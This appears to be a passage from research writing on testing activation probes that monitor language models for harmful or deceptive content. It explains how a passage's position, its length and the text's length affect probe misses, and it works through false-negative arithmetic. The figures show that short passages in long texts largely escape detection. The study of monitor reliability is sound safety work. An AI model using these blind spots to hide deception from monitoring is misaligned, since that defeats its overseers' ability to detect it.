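Placing the same passage at the start and end of a long text helps to find why a probe misses it. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, a passage at the start has the same activations however much text follows it. If the probe detects the passage alone but misses it at the start of a long text, the mask, pooling or threshold must be responsible. If a new threshold for that length fixes the problem, the threshold was the cause. Tokens in a passage at the end can attend to everything before them, so their activations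 may have changed too. If the passage's token scores fall as the preceding text grows, changing the pooling rule may not be enough.

Deception needs a different version of this test, because pasting a false sentence into a reply doesn't make the model that reads it deceptive. The model has to produce the deception itself, in replies where researchers vary the amount of true text before and after it. Omissions and plans that last several turns have no passage to insert, so researchers would have to vary the number of turns over which the model has a reason to deceive.

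These false-negative rates determine how much a negative result lowers the chance that a text contains a harmful passage. Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains such a passage, and that in 200,000-token texts, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe misses 5% of 1,000-token passages and 90% of 10-token ones. A negative result then lowers the chance to about 1 in 20,000 if harmful passages are 1,000 tokens long, but only to about 1 in 1,100 if they are 10 tokens long, which is barely below the original 1 in 1,000.

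The conclusion holds only for passages like those tested, in texts of similar size. When the harmful passage's length is unknown, an average over all 27 combinations could be misleading, because it depends on how many of each kind the researchers included. The safer figure is the highest false-negative rate among the lengths and positions that could plausibly occur.
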